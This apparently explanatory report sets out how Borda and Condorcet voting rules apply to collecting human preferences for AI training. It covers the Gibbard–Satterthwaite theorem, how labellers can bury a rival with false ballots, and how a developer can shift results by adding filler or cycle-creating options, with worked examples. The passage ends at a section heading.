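# Manipulating Borda and Condorcet votes on AI behaviour: false ballots and control over the options

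## How preferences over AI behaviour are collected and counted

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots ask people how those systems should behave, and people disagree. For example, some want a chatbot to share its opinions on politics and others do not. One model cannot satisfy everyone, so the company needs a procedure for combining conflicting judgments into a single result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, covers such procedures and the ways people manipulate them.

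A participant is anyone whose preferences count, such as a paid labeller, a survey respondent or an ordinary user. Participants can misreport their preferences. The developer, the organisation that trains the system, can choose the ballot, which is the set of behaviours or responses that participants judge. How much either can influence the result depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the participants' answers into one outcome. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet proposed rival ideas about that rule in eighteenth-century France, and the field is still divided over them.

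### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using human judgments in training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' requests. The developer then collects people's preferences between responses and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that scores each response. Finally, the developer has the language model generate responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to favour responses that score well. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Developers also train models directly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, but a program can't check answers to disputed political questions in this way.

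A labeller typically sees a prompt and two responses and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers usually reduce this rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown. Both responses may be wrong, and the label carries no information about responses the labeller didn't see.

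The usual reward model rests on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scored response a chance of about 73%, and a two-point gap about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that this method treats labellers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. If labellers compare only two responses and split 60–40, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41, whether every labeller was unsure or 60% were certain of one response and 40% were certain of the other.

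The last step can magnify the split. Developers reward high scores but penalise drift from the starting model, and they choose how strong the penalty is. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often, then with one setting in the formula that Halpern and colleagues use, the trained model gives the majority's response 60% of the time. If high scores count ten times as much relative to the penalty, that rises to about 98%.

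So training combines preferences whether or not anyone intended a vote. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) assigns each training method a corresponding voting rule. For the standard reward model, that rule is close to Borda's, though the proof depends on which responses the developer samples.

Some developers also work from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a language model judges which of two responses fits them better. Those judgments replace human ones in training the reward model. The method is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. But people disagree about principles too. Conitzer, Freedman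 and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that someone must still decide who has a say in the principles and how to combine what they want. Several public consultations have since tried to address this problem.

### One question and three answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its own opinion on a disputed political question. Researchers do study this sort of case. Serina Chang and Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley led the survey behind *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which asked people to evaluate possible AI responses on topics such as abortion and immigration, and also recorded where they themselves stood. A much smaller version is enough to show how the counting works. The ballot has three answers:

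- A sets out the main positions and takes none.
- B gives a hedged opinion.
- C gives a blunt opinion.

Five participants rank them. Three want neutrality and, failing that, caution, so they rank A first, B second and C last. The other two think a chatbot that dodges the question is useless, so they rank B first, C second and A last.

Under the Borda count, each option gets one point for every option that a participant ranks below it, and the highest total wins.

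| | A (neutral) | B (hedged) | C (blunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three who rank A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two who rank B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Borda total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins the Borda count. When the options are compared two at a time, A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. This makes A the Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. A Condorcet rule is any rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. With the same honest ballots, the chatbot therefore stays neutral under every Condorcet rule but gives a hedged opinion under the Borda count.

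Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. Majorities prefer X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10) and Z to X (15 to 8). These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

Condorcet rules differ in how they handle a cycle. The later examples use minimax, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. X loses to Z by seven votes, Z loses to Y by three, and Y loses to X by one, so minimax picks Y. The Borda count picks Z, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, picks X. When there is a Condorcet winner, minimax picks it because it has no defeats. In the chatbot example, that winner is A.

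### The case for each rule

Borda, in *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*, a paper in the French Academy's volume for 1781, wanted to use all the information in a ranking. A ranking of A over B over C doesn't show whether B is closer to A or to C, so Borda treated the two steps as equal and counted both. On this view, the size of a victory matters. B beats C unanimously, while A beats C only narrowly. Nobody ranks B last, but two of the five voters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability. They also report the standard complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A chatbot's hedged opinion could be seen as either broadly acceptable or bland.

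Condorcet objected to using the extra information. In a translation by Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, he says Borda's rule "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments" because it uses votes that compare Peter or Paul with Jack to decide between Peter and Paul. The same happens in the chatbot example. Three people out of five prefer A to B, and B overtakes A only because it gets five points against C while A gets three, even though nobody ranks C first. The drawback of Condorcet's view is that a bare majority gets its way however much the minority dislikes the result.

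The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the debate between Borda's and Condorcet's approaches as unsettled. Borda's modern defenders include Donald Saari and Michael Dummett, and Condorcet's include Mathias Risse and Steven Brams. Ambuehl and Bernheim studied how ordinary people make such group decisions. Their subjects saw how the five members of a group ranked a set of options, usually three, and chose one for the group, with real consequences such as who had to do which task. Few subjects chose as a Condorcet rule would. More than 60% followed rules that favour compromise even more strongly than Borda's, and the results were similar in samples from the United States and Sweden.

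That is decent evidence that many people would accept B as the fair outcome, but not evidence about manipulation, because the experimenters gave their subjects accurate rankings and removed any reason to lie. Borda reportedly said that he intended the rule for honest voters.

### Asking, counting and writing the options

The method of asking is separate from the method of counting. Pairwise elicitation asks participants which of two options they prefer, one pair at a time, and it is compatible with either rule. Suppose the developer in the example asks all five participants about all three pairs instead of requesting a ranking. Across the fifteen answers, the options win 6, 7 and 2 times, which are also their Borda scores. The option that a majority prefers to each of the others is A. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry likewise notes that Borda and Condorcet both compared options in pairs,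 but Borda counted votes while Condorcet counted victories.

Cleaning the data before training can therefore change the outcome. Halpern and colleagues observe that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model, and discard the size of the majority as noise. Under idealised conditions, this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the chatbot now stays neutral, even though the participants answered the same questions in the same way.

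Who writes the options is a separate choice from how preferences are collected and counted. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a system where AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, sorts ten methods by who writes the candidate statements and who chooses among them. In the version its designers deployed, each representative both writes statements and ranks the whole pool. In another, a single request to a language model produces fifteen candidates, which the representatives then rank. Two variants of this second method keep the same voters and counting but change the options on the ballot, because the model is told to generate distinct policy directions in one and distinctive minority positions in the other.

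In RLHF the options usually come from the developer's own model. The reason is practical, since according to Lambert preference data work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. As a result, the developer determines the options on the ballot, even without intending to.

### What a developer controls

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of people now make most of the consequential choices in AI development. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, asks what such people could do if they wanted a particular result. Baum divides the design of any collective choice into three decisions: who has standing, how to measure what they value, and how to aggregate it. In training, these decisions give a developer five ways to influence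 the result: the choice of people, prompts, options, pairs to compare, and aggregation rule.

The developer chooses whose preferences to collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors do not yield society's preferences. In the example, replacing one of the three neutrality supporters with a third person who ranks B, C, A makes B the winner under both rules. The developer also chooses the prompts. It can use loaded wording, or leave out political questions and let the model extrapolate from prompts about cooking and coding.

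Baum names restricting the options as one way for designers to obtain the values they already favour. Even with a fixed list of options, the developer decides which pairs labellers see and how often. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, notes that labelling operations may show some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, more than others, and that this changes the implicit voting rule. The developer can also change the rule openly. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) construct training objectives that correspond to different classical voting rules, so a developer can switch rules by changing one formula.

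Baum's evidence is mostly analogy with practices such as gerrymandering and sham elections, and the paper documents no case of a developer using any of these methods for gain. Its most useful observation is that when several designs are ethically defensible, a designer can work out which one will produce the result they prefer, adopt it for that reason, and defend it on ethical grounds. Someone who sees only the design cannot tell whether it was chosen in good faith.

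From here on, this report focuses on the options and the pairs. These are the means of manipulation that a change in how people are asked might plausibly weaken, and outsiders can seldom inspect them. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model had been released with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them.

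## What the theorems say about participants who misreport

Participants can manipulate the vote only by giving false answers. A developer could try to remove the temptation by choosing a strategyproof rule, under which no participant can gain by lying. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no acceptable rule of the ordinary kind is strategyproof, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, independently proved the same result.

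### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

$P_i$ is participant $i$'s true ranking of the options, and $f(P_1, \dots, P_n)$ is the option that a rule picks when everyone is honest. Participant $i$ can manipulate the rule if, for some set of ballots from the others, submitting a false ranking $P_i'$ produces a winner that $i$ prefers to the one $P_i$ would produce. The rule is strategyproof if no participant can manipulate it.

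The theorem concerns rules that accept every possible ranking, always pick exactly one winner, and don't use chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win under it, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular participant always gets their favourite among the possible winners, whatever the others submit. If only two options can win, a majority vote between them gives nobody a reason to lie and is not a dictatorship.

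*A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) starts with a group that controls the result and shows repeatedly that some smaller group inside it must have the same control, until one person is left. A short argument in that style assumes that the rule is strategyproof and that every option on the ballot can win. It takes five steps, the first of which also appears in Demuynck's lecture notes, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026).

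1. *A winner keeps winning unless it loses ground.* Suppose A wins, and one participant then submits a new ballot on which every option that was below A is still below A. A must still win. Suppose B won instead. If the old ballot had B above A, someone who truly held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot had B below A, so does the new one, and someone who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.
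2. *An option cannot win if everyone ranks some other option above it.* Suppose everyone ranks A above B and B wins anyway. Move A to the top of every ballot. B loses no ground, so B still wins. But some set of ballots makes A win, and changing those ballots into the new ones costs A no ground either, because A is at the top of all of them. Both options would have to win, which is impossible.
3. *One set of ballots can prove a group's power.* Suppose A wins when every member of a group ranks A above C and everyone else ranks C above A. Then C can never win while the whole group ranks A above C. Moving A and C to the top of every ballot, in their existing order, costs the winner no ground, and extra support for A cannot hurt A. So the group can block C with A.
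4. *A group that can block one option with another can block any option with any other.* Suppose the group can block C with A. Let its members rank B, A, C and everyone else C, B, A, with any remaining options lower. A cannot win, because everyone prefers B, and the group blocks C. So B wins although only the group ranks B above C, and by step 3 the group can block C with B. If the members rank A, C, B and everyone else C, B, A, the same reasoning shows that they can block B with A. Repeating these two moves covers every pair.
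5. *Such a group contains a smaller one.* By step 2, all the participants together can block anything. Split them, or any smaller group with this power, into two parts. Let one part rank A, B, C, the other part C, A, B, and everyone outside the group B, C, A, which is the pattern behind majority cycles. B cannot win, because the whole group prefers A. If A wins, only the first part ranked A above C, so that part can block anything by itself. If C wins, only the other part ranked C above B, so that part can. Keep splitting until one person remains. That person can block everything except their own favourite, so their favourite always wins.

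The theorem shows that every rule other than a dictatorship has at least one set of ballots at which someone could gain by lying. It does not show how often such ballots occur, how hard the useful lie is to find, or how much harm it does. In the earlier chatbot example, three people ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, A. Nobody there can gain by lying under a Condorcet rule, because the three already get their favourite and the other two already rank A last.

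Nurmi, in *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences*, notes that the theorem does not directly cover most real voting rules, because they can end in ties. But Nurmi also reports a theorem by Peter Gärdenfors that, even when ties are allowed, any Condorcet rule that treats all participants alike and all options alike is manipulable. Gärdenfors did find a rule that can't be manipulated when nobody ranks two options as equal. It picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares every option a winner. But a developer with one model to train has to break the tie, and the method used to break it becomes part of the rule.

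Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't stop participants from gaining by misreporting. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, prove that a strategyproof rule that reliably produces a clear winner can use only the order in which people rank the options, not how strongly they feel. In their example, a voter whose honest grades for two candidates are 8 and 7 out of 10 does better to report 10 and 1. A labeller who can mark a response as "much better" has the same incentive to exaggerate if the developer gives that answer more weight than "better".

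### Rules that use chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether a lottery could avoid the problem. Under such a rule, the ballots determine each option's probability of winning. Which of two lotteries a participant prefers depends on how much better one option is than another, and a ranking doesn't include that information. Gibbard therefore called a rule strategyproof only if no false ballot could raise a participant's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their true ranking.

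Some rules do pass this test. A developer could draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Or it could draw two options at random and use everyone's rankings to hold a majority vote between them. If the pair is A and B, a false ballot from a participant who prefers A can change the result only in B's favour. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings without ties is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single participant's ballot or can pick only from two fixed options.

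These rules can pick an option that most or even all participants rank below another. Suppose two participants rank A, B, C, D and one ranks B, A, C, D. Drawing a ballot gives A a two-thirds chance of winning and B one-third. Drawing a pair gives A a one-half chance, B one-third and C one-sixth, so C can win even though all three participants prefer both A and B to it. Gibbard showed that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that never picks an option everyone ranks below another must work by drawing a ballot, though some ballots may have a higher chance of being drawn than others.

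Drawing a ballot can also miss a good compromise. Suppose two people have opposite favourites but like the same second choice almost as much. Both would rather have that second choice for certain than toss a coin between their favourites, but drawing a ballot never selects it. Gibbard proved that if the rule must also avoid lotteries that everyone would swap for another, only dictatorship satisfies the requirements.

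Gibbard called these examples unattractive, which is hard to dispute for a one-off decision. A chatbot is a slightly different case because it answers the same question many times. A developer could use the lottery to set how often the chatbot gives each answer, in proportion to the support for it. The drawback is that two users who ask the same question may see the chatbot behave differently.

### Burying a rival under the Borda count

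With the same three participants, one false ballot is enough to change the Borda winner. On honest ballots, A beats B by 8 points to 7. The third participant prefers B, and can make B win by reporting B, C, D, A instead of B, A, C, D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest totals | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Totals after the lie | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

B now wins by 7 to 6. The liar had already ranked B first and could not give it more points, but could take two points from A by moving it from second place to last, a tactic called burying.

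Teplova and Ianovski, in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, show how to construct the most effective false ballot under rules that award points by position. The participant puts the options they prefer to the honest winner at the top, starting with whichever has the most points from the other participants. They rank the remaining options below these, from weakest to strongest. If any false ballot from that participant can produce a winner they prefer, this one does. Here the method gives B, D, C, A, which also makes B win by 7 to 6.

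Without D on the ballot, the lie would fail. A would lead by 5 to 4 on honest ballots, and burying A would take away only one of its points, producing a tie. *The Manipulability of Other Voting Systems for Three or More Candidates*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, explains that with exactly three options, a single liar can never replace one outright Borda winner with another that they prefer. With four or more options and at least two participants, there is always some set of ballots that makes this possible.

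With $m$ options on the ballot, someone who would honestly rank a rival second can take $m-2$ points from it by ranking it last. That is one point with three options, two with four, and eight with ten. If everyone honestly ranks the additional options below both A and B, A's lead over B stays the same however many there are, but each one lets the liar take away another point. This works even with options that have no support, such as D, which everyone honestly ranks last. So whoever adds weak options to a Borda ballot can make burying easier without changing the honest result.

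### Burying under minimax

A Condorcet rule is harder to manipulate in this example. Two of the three participants prefer A to every other option, so A remains the Condorcet winner whatever the third reports. Burying can succeed only if it makes another option beat or tie A, and D has no other supporters.

A group can still do it. Suppose nine participants have these preferences:

- 3 rank A, B, C
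- 4 rank B, A, C
- 2 rank C, A, B

A wins the Borda count with 12 points to B's 11 and C's 4. A is also the Condorcet winner, since it beats B 5 to 4 and C 7 to 2. Suppose some of B's four supporters bury A by reporting the ranking B, C, A.

| B supporters who bury A | Borda totals (A, B, C) | Borda winner | Votes for A against C | Minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 11, 4 | A | 7 to 2 | A |
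| 1 | 11, 11, 5 | A and B tie | 6 to 3 | A |
| 2 | 10, 11, 6 | B | 5 to 4 | A |
| 3 | 9, 11, 7 | B | 4 to 5 | A and B tie |
| 4 | 8, 11, 8 | B | 3 to 6 | B |

Two voters can make B win under the Borda count by misreporting, but under minimax all four must do so. If only two misreport, A still beats both rivals and wins under minimax. With three, the results form a cycle in which A beats B by one vote, B beats C by five and C beats A by one, so A and B tie. If the fourth also misreports, A loses to C by three votes and B wins.

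One example can't show that minimax is always safer. Teplova and Ianovski used a strict comparison in which one rule counts as more manipulable than another only if it is manipulable at every set of ballots where the other is. They applied it to versions of the Borda count that award points only to the top few places. With more than two voters, they could not order any of these versions by manipulability, because each was safe at some set of ballots where another was not. They did not compare Borda with Condorcet rules. How often each rule is manipulable is a separate question that requires simulations.

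### Where majority rule is strategyproof

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that participants may have any ranking at all. If their preferences have enough in common, its conclusion may not hold for majority rule. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. The options lie along a line, and each participant has a favourite and likes the options less the further they are from it in either direction. The three chatbot answers could form such a line, from neutral through hedged to blunt. Someone whose favourite is the neutral answer would then prefer hedged to blunt.

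Suppose an odd number of participants each name their favourite, and the rule picks the median. The median is the Condorcet winner, because the median participant and everyone to the left form a majority that prefers it to any option further right, and the same holds in the other direction. Participants also can't gain by lying. Someone whose favourite is to the left of the median can move it only by claiming a favourite to its right, which moves the result further from what they want. If the rule took the average instead, someone who wanted a 5 on a seven-point scale could raise an average of 4 by reporting 7.

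Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a family of median rules is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. These rules add fixed votes, set in advance, to the participants' own and take the median of them all. *Aggregation* presents them as a way to escape the impossibility result. They remove a participant's reason to lie, but the developer can still skew the result through the choice of fixed votes. With nine participants and eight fixed votes at one end of the line, the median is always the participants' favourite closest to that end.

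Majority rule can also be strategyproof when preferences are not single-peaked. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that it is, even against groups that lie together, as long as the rankings people may hold do not include all three that make up a cycle (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B). Suppose X is the Condorcet winner when everyone votes honestly, and a group lies to make Y the Condorcet winner instead. The members prefer Y to X, so their honest ballots already rank Y above X. Their lies therefore add nothing to Y's votes against X, and X still beats Y.

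Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly studied elections that always have a Condorcet winner. They proved that with an even number of participants and at least four options, picking that winner is the only strategyproof rule that treats all participants alike and all options alike.

These results assume that the false ballots obey the same restriction as the honest ones. In the example with nine participants, the honest preferences are single-peaked on a line with A between B and C. The lie B, C, A is not, because it puts the middle option last. If participants can submit any ranking, the four liars get their way under minimax. Nurmi criticises the Campbell–Kelly theorem on these grounds, and uses an example by Alexander Mayer in which one liar is enough. Three participants rank five options:

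- A, C, B, D, E
- B, C, A, E, D
- E, D, C, A, B

C beats every other option by 2 to 1. The first participant then reports A, D, B, E, C. C now beats only A, while A beats B, D and E, so A wins under Copeland's rule. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, so the theorem does not apply.

Dasgupta and Maskin offer a remedy for ballots that accept any ranking. If there is no Condorcet winner, their rule picks at random from the smallest set of options that all beat every option outside it. When the four B supporters bury A, the rule gives A, B and C equal chances. Dasgupta and Maskin treat the rule as strategyproof because the liars might end up with C, but that assumes any risk of a worse result deters them. By Gibbard's expected-utility test, the B supporters would gain from lying if they prefer B to A by more than they prefer A to C.

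None of this protects the Borda count. In the example with four options, the honest rankings and the lie B, C, D, A are all single-peaked on the line A, B, C, D, and the lie still works.

Preferences over AI behaviour are most likely to be single-peaked when a question concerns one thing that varies by degree, such as how readily a chatbot shares its political opinions, and everyone sees the options in the same order. They are much less likely to be single-peaked when people compare whole responses, which can differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, because people weigh these differently. Preferences may not be single-peaked even on a single scale, such as one that runs from neutral to hedged to blunt. Someone who wants a chatbot either to speak plainly or to stay out of politics might rank blunt first, neutral second and hedged last. Such rankings can create a cycle when some other people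 rank neutral, hedged, blunt and others rank hedged, blunt, neutral.

Teplova and Ianovski doubt that any real-world preferences are truly single-peaked. Dasgupta and Maskin say that Condorcet winners nearly always exist in places such as Australia and Ireland, where voters have long ranked candidates. These views are compatible, because a few unusual rankings can break single-peakedness without causing a cycle. But participants in the examples above still gained by lying, even though there was a Condorcet winner.

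A developer could prevent burying by asking participants only for a position on a scale and taking the median. But people whose true preferences don't fit the scale may still have a reason to lie. Suppose two of five participants favour neutral, one hedged and two blunt, so the median is hedged. If one of the blunt supporters ranks hedged last, they get a better result by saying "neutral", which moves the median there. The developer would also choose the scale.

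### Whether false ballots do any harm

Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, argue that democrats worry too much about strategic voting and that some of it is perfectly sincere. In the 2000 US presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because Nader had no real chance and they wanted to stop George W. Bush. They voted for Gore because they wanted him to win. Dowding and van Hees compare this to buying beer when champagne is too expensive, which doesn't mean the buyer prefers beer. Plurality voting, under which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, allows only this kind of manipulation.

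That defence doesn't extend to burying. The B supporters already rank B first, and they lie by claiming to prefer other options to A. Dowding and van Hees prove that a voting rule prevents insincere manipulation only if the winner still wins when some people submit new ballots with that winner at the top, whatever else they change. The Borda count fails this test because B wins when one person submits the false ballot B, C, D, A but loses when the same person submits the honest ballot B, A, C, D, though B is at the top of both. Minimax also fails, because B loses when the four B supporters switch back to their honest ballots.

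Dowding and van Hees also make a broader argument in reply to Satterthwaite, who had objected in his doctoral thesis that manipulation gives an advantage to people who understand the rule, wastes effort on finding out what others want, and makes results hard to predict. They argue that the real problem is unequal information. In their view, the chance to vote strategically is good for democracy because it encourages people to learn how the rule works and what others think. They also cite simulations by Aki Lehtinen in which strategic voting under some rules left voters better off on average. They concede that manipulation may do great harm in some cases.

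Dasgupta and Maskin give two reasons for wanting a strategyproof rule anyway. False ballots stop the rule from producing the results its designers intended. Strategic voting also burdens conscientious people, who must work out what everyone else will do as well as what they want. In *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, a master's thesis that reviews this debate, Laiho (2026) finds the ethics of strategic voting contestable and concludes that anyone who objects to a rule because it can be manipulated should explain what harm they have in mind.

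For AI behaviour, one such harm is that the developer is misled about what people want. A survey or labelling project is partly meant to find this out, and false answers defeat that purpose even when they don't change the winner. The civic benefits also seem less likely. Voters in an election can follow polls and argue with one another, but a labeller who works alone and never sees the result has little chance to learn what others think.

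Manipulation can also leave most participants worse off. Nurmi points out that other participants may retaliate with false ballots, which can make the original plan fail. Suppose all four B supporters in the nine-person example bury A, and the three A supporters respond by burying B. C, which seven of the nine participants honestly rank last, then wins the Borda count with 11 points to 8 each for A and B. C also wins under minimax, since it beats A by 6 to 3 and B by 5 to 4.

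## What the theorems say about adding and removing options

A developer can change the result of a vote by choosing which options go on the ballot. This is possible even if every participant reports their true ranking and adding or removing one option doesn't change how anyone ranks the others.

In the chatbot example, three participants rank A (neutral) first, B (hedged) second and C (blunt) third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. If the ballot contains only A and B, A wins 3 to 2 under both the Borda count and every Condorcet rule. When the developer adds C, A still wins under every Condorcet rule, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and C cannot win because everyone ranks it below B.

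### How filler options change a Borda result

Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, give a method that shows where B's lead comes from. Two options can be compared under the Borda count by giving each one a point for every person who prefers it to the other, plus a point for every option that person ranks between the two. A gets 3 points, because its three supporters rank nothing between A and B. B gets 2 points for its two supporters and 2 more because both rank C between B and A, so B leads 4 to 3. An option that someone ranks above both A and B, or below both, doesn't affect that person's contribution. If nobody ranks anything between A and B, the Borda count and a majority vote put them in the same order.

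C is therefore a filler option, and a developer can add more than one. Suppose a share $p$ of participants rank A first, B second and $k$ fillers below both. The rest rank B first, the fillers next and A last. Each A supporter gives A one more point than B. Each B supporter gives B $k+1$ more points than A, one for A itself and one for each filler. B wins when

$$(1-p)(k+1) > p, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < \frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

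| Fillers | Options on the ballot | B wins if A's share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 5 | 80% |
| 8 | 10 | 90% |

With eight fillers, B wins even if 89% of participants prefer A.

No other arrangement of the same number of options could overturn a larger majority. With $m$ options on the ballot, everyone who ranks A first gives it at least one point more than any rival, and everyone else can give a rival at most $m-1$ points more than A. A must therefore win if more than $(m-1)/m$ of participants rank it first. Baharad and Nitzan (2003) identify the same fraction in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability* as the smallest majority whose first choice is sure to win under the Borda count when everyone votes honestly.

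These figures come from the rankings most favourable to B, in which all of A's supporters rank B second and all of B's supporters rank A last. In general, a filler reduces A's lead by one point for each person who ranks it below B and above A, and increases the lead by one point for each person who ranks it below A and above B.

But the developer doesn't need the full pattern to overturn a modest majority. Suppose 60% of participants prefer A, and none of them ranks a filler between A and B. B wins if its supporters rank an average of more than half a filler between B and A. If A's supporters each rank one filler between A and B, B's supporters must average more than two between B and A. If both groups rank the same number of fillers between the two, A keeps its lead however many fillers there are.

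So the fillers have to divide the two groups in the right way. A developer could do this by writing worse versions of B. If B is a hedged opinion, the fillers could be the same opinion with a clumsy sentence or an irrelevant detail added. Everyone would prefer B to the fillers. People who want neutrality would rank B and the fillers below A, while people who want an opinion might still prefer a clumsy one to none. The fillers couldn't be so bad that B's supporters preferred A to them.

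### What a new option must do under a Condorcet rule

Fillers of this kind don't work under a Condorcet rule. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and the developer adds D. Adding D doesn't change how anyone ranks the old options against each other, so majorities still prefer A to each of them. If a majority also prefers A to D, then A beats every other option on the longer ballot and every Condorcet rule must pick it. D can displace A only if at least half of the participants prefer D to A, which with an odd number of participants means a majority. If the developer adds several options, A can lose only if at least one of them beats or ties it. In the filler pattern, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers A to the fillers, so A still wins whether the developer adds one filler or eight.

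The developer also has little control over which option benefits. If A loses its place and the longer ballot has a new Condorcet winner, that winner must beat A. A had already beaten every other option on the original ballot, so the new winner must be one of the additions. The developer can therefore replace A with something that a majority likes better, but it can't use an addition to make B win unless the longer ballot has no Condorcet winner.

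Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, studied a strict Condorcet rule under which no option wins if there is no Condorcet winner. They credit John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick with proving that adding options under this rule can never turn a losing option into the winner. An option that fails to beat a rival will still fail to beat that rival on a longer ballot. However, *Anyone but Him* adds that new options can stop the current winner from winning. A developer that has to train a model needs a result, so the outcome then depends on the method it uses when there is no Condorcet winner.

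Some rules that use rankings don't give a Condorcet winner this protection. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) discusses an example with 100 voters under instant runoff. A Democrat beats a Progressive by 66 to 34. A Republican then enters, and 37 of the Democrat's supporters rank the Republican first and the Democrat second. The Democrat now has only 29 first places, the fewest of any candidate, and is eliminated. The Progressive then beats the Republican by 63 to 37. The Democrat loses because the Republican entered, although 63 voters prefer the Democrat to the Republican.

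### Adding an option that creates a cycle

Under a Condorcet rule, the developer can still help B by finding an option that beats A but loses to B. Suppose nine participants have these honest preferences:

- 3 rank A, B, D
- 4 rank B, D, A
- 2 rank D, A, B

On a ballot with only A and B, A wins 5 to 4. When the developer adds D, the majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B by one vote, B beats D by five and D beats A by three. Minimax and the Borda count then both pick B.

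With D in place of C, these are the same rankings as in the earlier example, where four B supporters buried A. Those four had to lie to create the cycle, but the developer gets the same result from honest participants by putting D on the ballot.

Changing from minimax to another well-known Condorcet rule doesn't help in this case. Three such rules are:

- *Ranked pairs* accepts the majority victories in order of size, from largest to smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
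- *Schulze's rule* looks for chains of victories that lead from one option to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and an option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.
- *Split Cycle*, which Holliday and Pacuit propose, finds the narrowest victory in every cycle and then discards all of those victories together. Any option that has no remaining defeat wins, and a tiebreaker is necessary if there are several.

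All three disregard A's one-vote victory over B and pick B.

Holliday and Pacuit defend this kind of result in a similar example, arguing that the fairest choice in a cycle is the option with only a slight defeat, even though another option would have won without the newcomer. Their argument is reasonable here too, because six of the nine participants prefer D to A, an objection to A that the shorter ballot did not show. But the developer can exploit the result even if it is fair. If it wants B and knows roughly what people think, it can include D, and if it wants A, it can leave D out and defend the shorter ballot as simpler.

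Holliday and Pacuit propose a more limited protection called stability for winners. If A would win without D, and more people prefer A to D than prefer D to A, then A should still be among the winners when D is added. This extends the Condorcet winner's protection to options that won a ballot without beating every other option on it. Split Cycle provides this protection, but ranked pairs and Schulze's rule do not. Stability for winners does not protect A in the example with nine participants, because most of them prefer D.

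The developer needs a cycle to make B win in this way. If the number of participants is odd and their preferences are single-peaked over the longer list of options, there won't be a cycle, and an added option can displace A only if most people prefer it to A.

### Leaving options out

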